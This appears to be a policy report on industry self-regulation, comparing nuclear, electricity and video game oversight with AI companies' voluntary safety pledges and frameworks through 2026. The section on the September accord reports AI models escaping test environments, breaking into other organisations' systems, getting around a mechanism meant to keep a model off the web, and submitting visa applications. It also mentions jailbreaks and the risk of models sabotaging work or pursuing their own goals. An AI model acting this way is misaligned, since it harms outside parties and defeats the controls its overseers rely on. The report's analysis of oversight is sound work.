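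The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors and can close them, backs up INPO's oversight. King and Lenox report that INPO has twice given the NRC its assessment of a plant, and that the NRC then made its own inspections and in one case ordered a shutdown. They borrow Rees's description of the agency as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". Because the NRC has access to the plants and can act if the private process fails, INPO can keep most of its reports confidential, which encourages people at the plants to speak openly. But confidentiality also prevents the public from judging INPO's work for itself.

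Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, notes that the United States has not had a nuclear accident since the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) was founded. He also cites 1998 research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that modelled INPO's effects and found that plants had fewer unexpected shutdowns and spent more time at full output. The chair of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) told him that INPO's inspections are "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does".

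The evidence on nuclear power is weaker than the evidence on chemicals. Every utility joined INPO, so researchers have no non-members to compare, and the NRC tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, which makes the effects of the two bodies hard to separate. Serious problems can also get past both of them. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a hole most of the way through the reactor's thick steel lid. The corrosion had gone on for years, and neither INPO's reviewers nor the NRC's inspectors had caught it.

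Nuclear operators also had an unusually strong financial reason to cooperate. An INPO executive told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million, so practices that make a plant safer often make it more profitable. The utilities barely competed with one another, and a utility with its own territory loses no customers when it teaches a neighbour how to run a reactor better. King and Lenox list nuclear power's reduced competition and smaller number of companies among its main differences from the chemical industry.

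Newer companies may not feel the same pressure. Camacho reports that only one of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for advanced reactors had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Others said they might join, and one hoped to do so within the year. But an adviser to the start-up Aalo Atomics said it was too early to commit before the NRC had settled how it would oversee small reactors. The NRC also plans to inspect power plants less often, and its chair defends the change by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture. The regulator is therefore relying more on a voluntary body that some newcomers have not joined.

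Other industries have found INPO hard to copy. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, a presidential commission considered a similar body for offshore drilling, which would have operated in addition to strong federal regulation (Claims Journal, 2010). The oil industry set up a Center for Offshore Safety the following year, but placed it inside the American Petroleum Institute, its main lobbying organisation. The commission had warned that lobbying made the institute less reliable as a setter of safety standards. INPO works only on safety and leaves lobbying to others.

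### Electricity: from voluntary standards to binding ones

Electricity companies depend on one another even more directly than nuclear operators do, because a failure on one company's lines can spread through the grid in minutes. After a blackout across the north-eastern United States in 1965, the companies founded a council, now the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), to write standards for keeping the grid stable. These standards were voluntary for more than three decades. Engineers knew what to measure, and nearly everyone in the industry accepted the rules in principle.

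On 14 August 2003, power lines belonging to FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, sagged into trees that the company had let grow too tall. Its alarm software had failed, so its operators did not notice, and the failures spread until about 50 million people in the United States and Canada had lost power. A joint US-Canadian investigation found that companies had violated NERC's standards and that these violations had contributed directly to the blackout. It recommended making the standards mandatory, with penalties. NERC had been asking Congress for enforcement powers since the late 1990s.

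In 2005, Congress authorized mandatory reliability standards for every owner, operator and user of the main power grid. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) drafts the standards, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them or sends them back. FERC cannot write a standard itself, but it can order NERC to produce one on a given subject. Both can fine companies that violate the standards, initially by up to $1 million per violation per day. NERC thus became a self-regulatory organization under government supervision, like FINRA in finance. When FERC reviewed the first 107 proposed standards in 2007, it approved 83 and required improvements to 56 of those.

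FERC's power to order a standard proved useful after gunmen shot out 17 transformers at a substation near San Jose, California, in April 2013. NERC had no binding rule on the physical protection of substations. In March 2014 FERC gave it 90 days to propose one. NERC did so in May, and FERC approved the standard that November. Eight months from order to approval is fast for a federal rule, but FERC didn't issue the order until nearly a year after the attack.

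NERC can also be slow when nobody orders it to act. In February 2011 cold weather knocked out power plants in Texas and neighbouring states, and staff at FERC and NERC recommended that generators prepare better for winter. NERC responded with voluntary guidance. Ten years later another winter storm killed more than 200 people and cut off power to more than 4.5 million homes and businesses in Texas. A binding cold-weather standard took effect only in 2023. NERC had the legal power to bind unwilling companies, but its members helped decide which rules to write, and winter protection would have cost many of them money.

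### Video games: a success with smaller stakes

Age ratings for video games are perhaps the best example of self-regulation working with little help from the state. The American industry founded the Entertainment Software Rating Board in 1994, after senators held hearings on violent games and threatened to legislate. Publishers send the board a description of a game's content and footage of its most extreme scenes, and its raters assign an age category. The FTC argues that industry schemes are particularly useful for informing consumers about new or complex products, and an age rating is a simple way to do this.

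Video game ratings keep games from being sold to children only if shops enforce them. In 2000 the FTC sent unaccompanied teenagers into shops to buy games rated "Mature", meant for people aged 17 and over, and 85 per cent succeeded. By 2013 only 13 per cent did. No federal law forbids these sales, and in 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent games to children on free-speech grounds. Self-regulation therefore does something here that American governments largely cannot. The government still contributed, because the threat of legislation helped to create the ratings board and the FTC's tests showed the public which retailers were selling to children.

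The video game ratings board can penalize publishers effectively even though membership is voluntary. Makers of the main consoles do not allow unrated games, and most large retailers will not stock them, so a publisher that refuses a rating loses most of its market. The board can also fine publishers that conceal content. In advertising, the founders of the industry's watchdog let advertisers challenge their competitors' misleading claims, according to ACC Docket. Competitors have good reason to report breaches that the offending company might not disclose.

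A failure in 2005 shows the limits of self-regulation by the video game industry's ratings board. An amateur programmer discovered a hidden sex scene in *Grand Theft Auto: San Andreas*, a game the board had already rated and that had sold millions of copies. The publisher had not told the board about the scene. The board changed the rating to "Adults Only", and large shops stopped selling the game. This remedy worked well enough because the main harm was that some children might have seen something unsuitable. But a scheme that relies on the developer's account of its product, and corrects mistakes after the sale, would be a poor way to handle an AI model that could help someone make a biological weapon.

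### Who joins, and who keeps the promise

Self-regulation schemes are rare. Nash counted only about seven American trade associations, out of thousands, with codes of environmental practice. Most were in industries that the public distrusted, that a few large firms dominated, and that sold to other businesses, so consumers knew little about individual companies. The textile industry was an exception, because only about a third of its members took part, and they used the code to stand out from competitors.

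*Industry Self-Regulation and Adverse Selection* (Lenox and Nash, 2003) compared four trade-association programmes using data on more than 4,000 firms in chemicals, textiles, and pulp and paper. Heavily polluting firms were more likely to join at least one programme, and cleaner firms were more likely to join another. The programmes that avoided attracting polluters had a history of expelling members that broke the rules. Four programmes are too few to prove that expulsion made the difference, and they also differed in their industries and codes. But the pattern matches theoretical predictions and the experience of Responsible Care.

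Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied when companies keep a promise to police themselves, using American industrial sites subject to federal air-pollution law between 1993 and 2003. Sites were more likely to follow through if regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and if the sites had made the commitment without an explicit threat of punishment. Sites with a poor record of obeying the law were less likely to keep the promise. These results count against replacing inspection with self-regulation, because sites followed through most where inspectors were most active. They also suggest that a government can weaken sincere commitments by extracting them under threat.

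### Which of these conditions hold for frontier AI?

Frontier AI has few companies, as nuclear power did. Thomas expects a supervised self-regulatory organisation for the industry to have perhaps a dozen members, compared with more than 3,000 in FINRA. A small group can watch one another closely, and the chief executives could all attend a single meeting like those INPO holds. Thomas recognises that a small membership also concentrates power, so he would add strong protection for whistleblowers.

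AI developers also share a reputation, though perhaps less completely than nuclear operators do. Nash found that the public tends not to distinguish between companies it rarely buys from directly. AI developers sell to the public under their own names, so a careful company may keep its customers after a rival's ordinary failure. But a catastrophe would probably bring restrictions on every company.

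Competition is a much bigger obstacle to self-regulation in AI than in nuclear power. Nuclear operators could share what they learned without losing customers, whereas an AI developer that explains how it fixed a dangerous behaviour may reveal how it trains its models. Incentives also vary by risk. AI companies will probably cooperate on problems that hurt their own business, such as stolen models and unreliable products, just as chemical companies seem to have reduced accidents. They have less reason to cooperate where safety is expensive and the harm falls on outsiders, which is where Responsible Care did worst.

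Measurement was easier in all of the older industries. Inspectors can count a reactor's unplanned shutdowns, measure a plant's emissions or check whether a utility has trimmed the trees near its power lines. They have no equally settled way to measure whether an AI model would deceive its users or help with an attack. Without such measures, auditors tend to check paperwork, as they did in the chemical industry, and an industry body has trouble justifying a severe penalty to a member that disputes the result.

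Frontier AI also lacks a strong public regulator to back up a private body. The NRC could close a reactor when INPO's pressure failed, and FERC can order NERC to write a standard that its members oppose. American officials have improvised when AI alarmed them, but no agency has a standing power to inspect frontier developers and halt an unsafe model. Large customers could supply some of this pressure by refusing to buy models that haven't passed an independent test, as shops refuse to stock unrated games. That would give developers a reason to have models tested before selling them, but it wouldn't address a dangerous model that a company used only internally.

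## What have AI companies promised governments?

No American agency can routinely inspect a frontier developer, so officials have mostly asked the companies for promises. The companies have made several sets since 2023, all voluntary. The promises differ most in how easily an outsider could tell if a company broke one.

### The White House and Seoul, 2023 and 2024

On 21 July 2023 President Biden brought seven companies to the White House: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) lists the eight promises they made. The companies would test their systems before release, partly with independent experts, and share information about risks with one another and with governments. They would protect unreleased models from theft and make it easier for outsiders to find and report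 flaws. They would also develop ways to mark AI-generated content, publish reports on what their systems could and could not do, study the harm AI might do to society, and build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

Some of these promises are much easier to break than others. A company that released a powerful new model without letting any outsider test it would clearly have broken its promise. But almost any spending would satisfy the promise to invest in cybersecurity. The companies also promised to build AI that helps with society's problems, which most of them already hoped to sell.

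The testing promise also covered fewer models than it seemed to. Ee and O'Brien point out in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that the pledge applied to frontier models, which its full text defined as models more powerful overall than those already on the market. It did not require companies to test a model slightly weaker than the best one available. O'Brien and Miller of the Associated Press noted at the time that the companies had agreed to some outside oversight, but nobody had specified who would do the auditing or hold them to account.

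Eight more companies joined in September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). Several of them did not train frontier models, so the testing promise required little of them.

Sixteen companies made a stricter promise in May 2024, when they signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul hosted by the British and South Korean governments. They included all seven companies from July 2023, along with Elon Musk's xAI, France's Mistral, South Korea's Samsung and China's Zhipu. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework would define the point at which a severe risk from a model became intolerable. If the company could not keep the risk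 below that point, it would not develop or deploy the model.

An outsider could, in principle, catch a company breaking this promise. If a company's framework ruled out any model that gave a beginner serious help with making a biological weapon, releasing one without safeguards would be a breach. But each company chose its own thresholds and could revise them later, so a company about to cross a threshold could avoid a breach by changing it first. Companies could also withhold details from the public when publishing them would increase the danger or reveal too much commercially sensitive information. The promise had no legal force, unlike the obligations that the EU's later code of practice helps companies meet.

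### Government testing in 2026

The American arrangements of 2026 grew out of agreements from August 2024, in which Anthropic and OpenAI each promised to give the US AI Safety Institute access to major new models before and after their release. The institute, part of the US Commerce Department, is now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and evaluates models for the federal government. The agreements gave it no veto, so a company that shared a model as promised could still release it without breaking its word, even if the model worried the testers.

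In June 2026 President Trump ordered officials to design a broader system that would let developers give the government a new model for up to 30 days before releasing it. The director of the National Security Agency, the American electronic intelligence service, would decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the government could classify the process behind that decision. A developer that declined the review would not break a promise, since the review would be voluntary.

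The government can also restrict models without a company's consent. On 12 June, it placed export controls on Anthropic's latest models because of their hacking abilities, then lifted them within weeks. Export controls restrict who abroad may receive a technology, so they are poorly suited to deciding whether a model is safe enough to release at home. These controls did not enforce a pledge, but they gave other developers a reason to hesitate before refusing a review.

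Officials presented the finished framework to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies at the White House on 4 August. SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026) reports that the administration had no plan to publish the details. The publicly known details come from people who were briefed. By Nolan's account, the framework applies to closed models, whose developers keep the internal parameters private, if they are state of the art and pose a risk to national security. One person familiar with the briefing said that officials had not clearly defined either condition. Companies should submit models that are close to launch, and officials from across the administration will review them.

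One reported term goes further than the earlier pledges by requiring the model to stay in a high-security environment during the review. The environment would log every access, and the developer's own staff could use the model only in limited ways. Companies often use a new model internally long before they sell it, and most oversight proposals don't cover that period. However, a review that begins when a model is nearly ready for launch would come after much of that internal use.

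Only a handful of companies were present when officials explained the framework, and smaller developers feared that a few large firms were shaping rules for everyone. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, appear to fall outside the framework. Some companies that make them did not know whether they could submit a model, and worried that customers would prefer closed products that seemed to have government approval. Others pointed out that the exclusion might help companies trying to catch up, because they would face fewer obstacles. The exclusion also covers the open-weight models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, which are among those that worry Washington most.

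People who disagree about much else objected to the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit that wants enforceable federal rules, argued that a rulebook for protecting the public cannot work if only technology companies know what is in it. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, complained of a "de facto licensing regime" that looked likely to be more arbitrary and burdensome than anything under Biden. Representative Lori Trahan, a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, wanted a civilian agency to do the work publicly.

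Hiding some of the tests may be reasonable, since a developer could train a model to pass a published list of hacking tasks. There seems to be less reason to hide which kinds of model the framework covers, or which "trusted partners" get early access to the most powerful ones. Nobody outside the arrangement can currently say what would count as breaking it.

### The September accord

On 29 September 2026 the leaders of six companies signed a two-page document with Trump at the White House, one page of which held the signatures. News reports call the document both the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The second name follows an executive order of the same day, in which Trump told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

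The signers were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Elon Musk of xAI and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Official lists from December include xAI's owner, SpaceX, instead of xAI. Microsoft and Amazon, which had signed both the 2023 pledge and the Seoul commitments, did not sign. Nor did any developer from outside the United States, so the accord covers fewer companies and countries than the Seoul commitments did.

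Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describe the four commitments in nearly the same terms:

1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training as well as after release. The controls cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and they should keep models from hacking or entering computer systems in unintended ways.
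2. **An internal team.** Staff with enough authority check that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems they find.
3. **An outside auditor or evaluator.** An independent organisation assesses whether the controls are working.
4. **A board committee.** Independent directors receive reports from the people who run the controls and from both sets of checkers, and make sure that the company deals with the problems.

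The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. According to the document, it may eventually make sense to turn these measures into law, but the companies committed to them either way.

The accord mentions hacking because of several incidents that summer. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta disclosed a similar incident. The accord is more specific about this danger than the 2023 pledge was. It also applies during training, whereas the 2023 promise on testing covered the period before release.

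The accord's design resembles the way large companies check their finances. Managers run controls over the accounts, internal auditors check the controls, an outside firm audits the results, and a committee of independent directors oversees the process. Listed American companies have had to do most of this by law since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Unlike the accord, the law also requires those companies to publish their accounts, makes executives liable for false ones, and set up a board to inspect the auditors.

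### What would count as breaking it?

A signer would break the accord if it never hired an outside auditor or if its board had no committee to receive the reports. Other breaches are hard to identify. Suppose an auditor finds that a developer's monitoring misses half of its models' attempts to break out of a test environment. The company has so far complied with the accord, because it hired the auditor and the auditor did the work. The board committee then has to make sure that the company fixes the problem, but the accord sets no deadline and does not require the company to stop using the model in the meantime.

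The accord also has no promise like the one made in Seoul to hold back a model that is too dangerous. Its signers promised to have controls and to check them, but they did not promise to keep risk below any particular level. A company could keep all four commitments and still release a model even if its auditor considered the release reckless. Outside certification in the chemical industry had the same weakness.

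Much also depends on the internal team's authority. On the day of the signing, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about its models' security months before the Hugging Face break-in, and that executives had pressed for faster testing (cited in Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). A team that can only report problems might not have changed that. Under the accord, the team can take its findings to independent directors, which is an improvement if the directors are willing to overrule the chief executive.

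Some signers will have to change very little to keep the promises. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, notes that the six companies had already adopted several of the practices. She also notes that existing safeguards had sometimes failed, as when the model behind the Hugging Face break-in got around a mechanism meant to keep it off the web.

Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. The White House announced no way to enforce the agreement. Asked about misuse, Trump said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would deal with bad actors. Duball observes that he left out the Federal Trade Commission. The commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, which might include a company that advertised its safety promises without keeping them. Breaking those promises could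 therefore have legal consequences in theory, but only if the government chose to bring a case.

### The December deadlines and the task force

The accord originally had no deadlines. On 3 December the six companies agreed on some with the administration, and the White House published them that evening. By 31 December 2026 each company should have formed an internal team to monitor model safety, hired an external auditor and announced a roadmap and timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have set minimum internal standards for those controls. It should also "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

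Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes the original report by the news site Semafor, which held that the meeting added heft to the accord. It did to some extent, because in January anyone will be able to ask each company who its auditor is and where its roadmap is, and a company without answers will look bad. The other deadlines are softer. Each company writes its own minimum standards, and a company that aimed to hold a board meeting but failed has not strictly broken its commitment. As Stan points out, the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could hire an auditor on 30 December and receive the first report in 2028.

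The Super Intelligence Force, a government task force, agreed these dates. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and its other members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). The vice chairs are Scott Kupor, Andrew Ferguson and Emil Michael, a senior defence official. Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, run a working group on the accord.

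The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, starting a 120-day period to work out how government should handle AI. That period ends in mid-February 2027, about two weeks after the companies' last deadline. Members asked the president's science advisers for a report on risk, covering critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control and accountability of models (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). They did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting.

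Michael is also building a system for companies to warn the government early about hacks, security breaches and "jailbreaks", the tricks that get a model past its safeguards. The task force's first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force's leaders warned the companies they would not tolerate late notification or failure to fix problems. They did not attach a penalty to the warning. Even so, a reporting system would fill a large gap in the accord, under which auditors report their findings to a company's directors and not to the government.

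### The Dumfries House Principles

The newest pledge, a set of ten principles, is the least demanding. In September 2026 King Charles met AI leaders, including Jensen Huang and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, at Dumfries House in Scotland and urged them to keep the technology under human control. The Ditchley Foundation, which organised the meeting, then developed the principles in confidential talks with participants and published them on 4 December.

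The principles are very general. Under them, AI should serve people and the environment, its benefits and burdens should be shared fairly, and humans should remain accountable where the stakes are highest. AI should also be safe, honest and transparent by design, and frontier developers should be cautious. Ditchley described the principles as values against which companies and governments could judge their choices, not as a system of regulation.

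It is unclear which companies have promised to follow the principles. LaCasse reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia had signed. Constantin (2026), in *King Charles’s AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI*, relays Ditchley's weaker claim that people from those companies and Amazon worked on the text, which does not oblige the companies to follow it. Because almost any product decision is compatible with "caution", a company could probably explain away any breach.

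In the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), a diplomatic statement of 10 November, governments declared that no state, company or international organisation could manage all the risks alone. This differs from Trump's position on self-policing.

### The pledges against a regulator's six tasks

The table compares what each arrangement provides for on paper.

| | Setting rules | Getting information | Checking compliance | Penalising breaches | Binding unwilling firms | Answering to the public |
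|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **White House, 2023** | Eight broad promises | Public reports on models; sharing with governments | Outside experts test models, but nobody checks the pledge as a whole | None | No | Public text |
| **Seoul, 2024** | Each company sets its own risk thresholds | Published safety frameworks | Mostly the company itself | None | No | Public frameworks, with some details withheld |
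| **Federal testing agreements** | No pass mark | Government testers use the models | Testers examine models, not company conduct | None | No | Limited |
| **June order and August framework, 2026** | Unpublished | Up to 30 days' access before release | Federal officials review models | None known | No, and open-weight models appear exempt | Terms kept private |
| **September accord, 2026** | Four layers of control; companies set the standards | Reports to directors; a government reporting system is planned | Internal team, outside auditor and board committee | None | No | Public text, but no duty to publish audits |
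| **Dumfries House, 2026** | Ten general values | None | None | None | No | Public text, drafted in confidence |

The September accord has the most developed checks, and the federal reviews give government the most direct view of unreleased models. A company that took part in both would face more scrutiny than any developer did in 2023. But the two run separately, so officials who review a model do not automatically see the auditor's report on the company that made it, and the auditor may never learn what the officials found. Officials and companies also added no penalties between 2023 and 2026.

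### The argument over the accord

Supporters see the accord as a starting point. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, writes for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, that the accord is in many ways a positive step and charts a path towards a self-regulatory standard for frontier AI. He adds that other questions about governing the technology remain unanswered. After the signing, Zuckerberg told reporters that it was a start and not the only thing the companies would ever do. Trump defended the accord by saying that the models are so complex that outsiders would struggle to examine them.

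The timing favours the supporters, because the companies promised outside audits in September, when Congress was at an impasse and the president opposed new legislation, and in December they agreed to hire the auditors by the end of the month. Trump's point about complexity is weaker, because the accord depends on an outsider being able to assess a developer's controls. If a private auditor can do that, a government inspector with similar training and access presumably could too.

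Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, rejects this approach. Duball quotes him arguing that only strong legal liability, regulation and a fundamental change in the race between developers can reduce the risks. In his view, companies make unsafe decisions because the public bears the consequences.

Pascal probably goes too far in ruling out everything else. An internal team might catch a fault that no legislator would have thought of, and a company gains from fixing flaws that would embarrass it. But the objection is right about incentives. Auditors make it more likely that a cheating developer is caught, but as in the game between two developers, that deters nobody if there is no penalty.

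The penalty could come from outside the accord. Customers could leave a developer whose controls had failed, a court could treat an ignored audit as evidence of negligence, and Congress could legislate. But customers would need to know what the auditor found, and the accord guarantees the auditor's report only to the company's directors.

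## Have AI companies kept their promises?

All six companies that signed the September accord had made similar promises before, so each has a record to judge. A company can break a promise, rewrite it before it becomes burdensome, or word it so loosely that nobody can tell whether the company kept it. A penalty for breaking promises does little to stop a company from rewriting them.

### Scores for the 2023 commitments

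In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues scored all 16 companies that signed the 2023 pledge, including Apple, which joined a year after the first group. They turned the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company paid people who reported flaws in its models. Two of the researchers answered them using what each company had published by the end of 2024. The two agreed on 76 per cent of the 480 answers before discussing the rest, and vague wording in the pledge caused much of the disagreement.

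OpenAI scored highest with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Amazon and Meta each scored 67 per cent, and Apple scored lowest with 13. The average was a little over half.

The companies did worst on protecting their models' weights, the numerical settings that a model acquires in training. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The average score on this promise was 17 per cent, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. Some largely build on other firms' models and have few weights to protect, but the White House had asked every company for the same promises. A company may also keep quiet about its security to avoid helping thieves. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each published enough to satisfy two of the three questions on weights, so other developers could probably say more than they do.

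Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier safety, took the top six places and averaged 74 per cent, against 41 per cent for the other companies. The Forum's published guidance on carrying out safety commitments may have helped, but its members were also early signers, are among the largest developers and have the most safety work to write about. Inflection, the only company from the July 2023 group outside the Forum, scored 37 per cent. One company is too few to separate the effect of membership from the effects of size and early commitment.

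These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. Wang and colleagues note that only one of the eight promises was about public reporting, so a company that scored zero on another promise may have done the work without publishing it. A company can also score a point while falling short in practice. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The scores also don't measure what the pledge changed. Every company described what its models could do, for example, but companies do that anyway to sell them.

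### Seoul and the AI Safety Index

Each company that signed the 2024 Seoul commitments promised to publish a safety framework by February 2025. Z.ai, which signed under its earlier name, Zhipu, broke that promise. It still had no published framework in June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute also advised Mistral, another signer, to publish a full framework.

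Companies have mostly kept their promise to publish safety frameworks. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have all done so. The Seoul signers also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks tolerable, and several have retreated from that promise. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own.

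The institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For this fourth edition of its index, it gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, using public documents and a survey that five of them answered. Seven outside experts graded the companies in six areas, and the institute averaged their grades. The table gives the overall results and the grades in three areas. "Existential safety" covers a company's plans for keeping control of extremely capable AI.

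| | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Safety framework | Governance | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | C+ | C+ | B- | B | D+ |
| **OpenAI** | C+ | C | C+ | C | D+ |
| **Google DeepMind** | C | C | C | C- | D |
| **Meta** | D | D+ | C- | D+ | F |
| **Z.ai** | D | D- | D- | F | F |
| **Alibaba Cloud** | D- | D- | D- | D- | F |
| **xAI** | D | F | D | F | F |
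| **DeepSeek** | D | F | F | F | F |
| **Mistral** | Not graded | F | F | F | F |

The experts used their own standards of good practice to judge the companies, and each could decide how much weight to give the evidence, so a company could keep every promise it had made and still get a D. One of the seven experts, Sneha Revanur, leads a group that campaigns for AI regulation, and a panel closer to the industry might have given higher grades. The ranking is probably more reliable than the grades, since Wang and colleagues used a different method and also ranked OpenAI, Anthropic and Google above Meta.

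Four companies' overall grades fell between the two editions, and only Meta's rose. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interpreted the findings as a sign that the voluntary system was weakening before governments had a lasting replacement.

### How a company safety framework works

A safety framework is a set of rules, each requiring a company to have certain safeguards if a model can do a certain dangerous thing. Anthropic published its version, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within a few months.

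The company first chooses capability thresholds. One of Anthropic's is the ability to significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make and use a chemical or biological weapon. Staff then test how close new models are to each threshold, and a model that reaches one needs stronger safeguards. For biological weapons, these include classifiers, which are programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous material. Anthropic also limits who can get an exemption from the classifiers, pays outsiders who find ways around them, and protects the model's weights more tightly.

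Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and a designated safety officer normally decide whether the evidence is good enough, then inform the board and a separate trust that helps oversee the company. At OpenAI, executives can overrule the internal Safety Advisory Group. The Future of Life Institute could not establish who at Google DeepMind, if anyone, could stop a release against the executives' wishes. It also found that xAI had thresholds but no procedure linking them to release decisions. In each case, the people who decide whether to delay a release are also accountable for what the delay costs the company.

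Testing is the least reliable step. Anthropic (2026) reports that its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing those tests does not prove that a model would help a real attacker. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such a trial ends.

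A similar problem came up over whether models could automate AI research. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the company's threshold for doing so. Crossing it would have required Anthropic to show that it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing goals of its own. Anthropic admitted that it was getting harder to rule out that a model had crossed the threshold, and that the judgement was more subjective than it would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway. A less careful company could have used the same uncertainty to justify doing nothing, and outsiders would have struggled to prove it wrong.

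### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

Anthropic's original policy included a promise to pause the scaling of its models, or delay releasing them, whenever the company could not keep up with its own safety procedures. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* described this promise as perhaps the policy's most notable feature. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, reads the early policy the same way. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still committed the company not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable.

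Anthropic had already loosened some of the details. In October 2024 it lengthened the time between rounds of testing from three months to six, after finishing one round three days late. In May 2025, the same month it first put the security standard for its more dangerous models into effect, it narrowed that standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic called the revision minor, but employees with privileged access are among the people best placed to steal a model.

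The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 went much further. It separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic no longer promises to meet the industry-wide standard alone. The policy still requires a delay in some circumstances, which depend on Anthropic's competitors. The table compares how the two versions treat a model that could greatly speed up AI research when Anthropic cannot yet make a strong case that the model is safe.

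| Situation | Before February 2026 | Since February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic is clearly ahead** | Stop until safeguards are adequate | Delay, unless the lead disappears |
| **Every close rival has strong safeguards** | Stop until safeguards are adequate | Delay until Anthropic's safeguards are at least as good |
| **A close rival is careless, or its safeguards are unknown** | Stop until safeguards are adequate | No duty to delay |

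In game-theory models of AI races, the dangerous case is a close race with a careless or secretive rival, and Anthropic has given up its promise in that case. The burden of proof also favours carrying on, because the company has to match its relevant competitors only if it has "strong evidence" about all of them, and rivals rarely publish that much about their unreleased models.

The new policy added some duties. Anthropic must publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months and explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that rivals would create the same danger anyway, the board and the trust must both approve the report. If the company removes important information from a report on the most capable models, an outside expert must review it. These measures make a decision to go ahead more visible, but the outside reviewer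 cannot block it.

### The argument over the change

Anthropic's main argument was that a company that stops alone lets the least careful developers set the pace and loses its ability to do safety research on the best models. It also argued that its ambiguous test results made a weak case for others to act, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that no company could meet some of the later requirements alone. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that the highest level of security against state hackers was not currently possible and would probably require government help.

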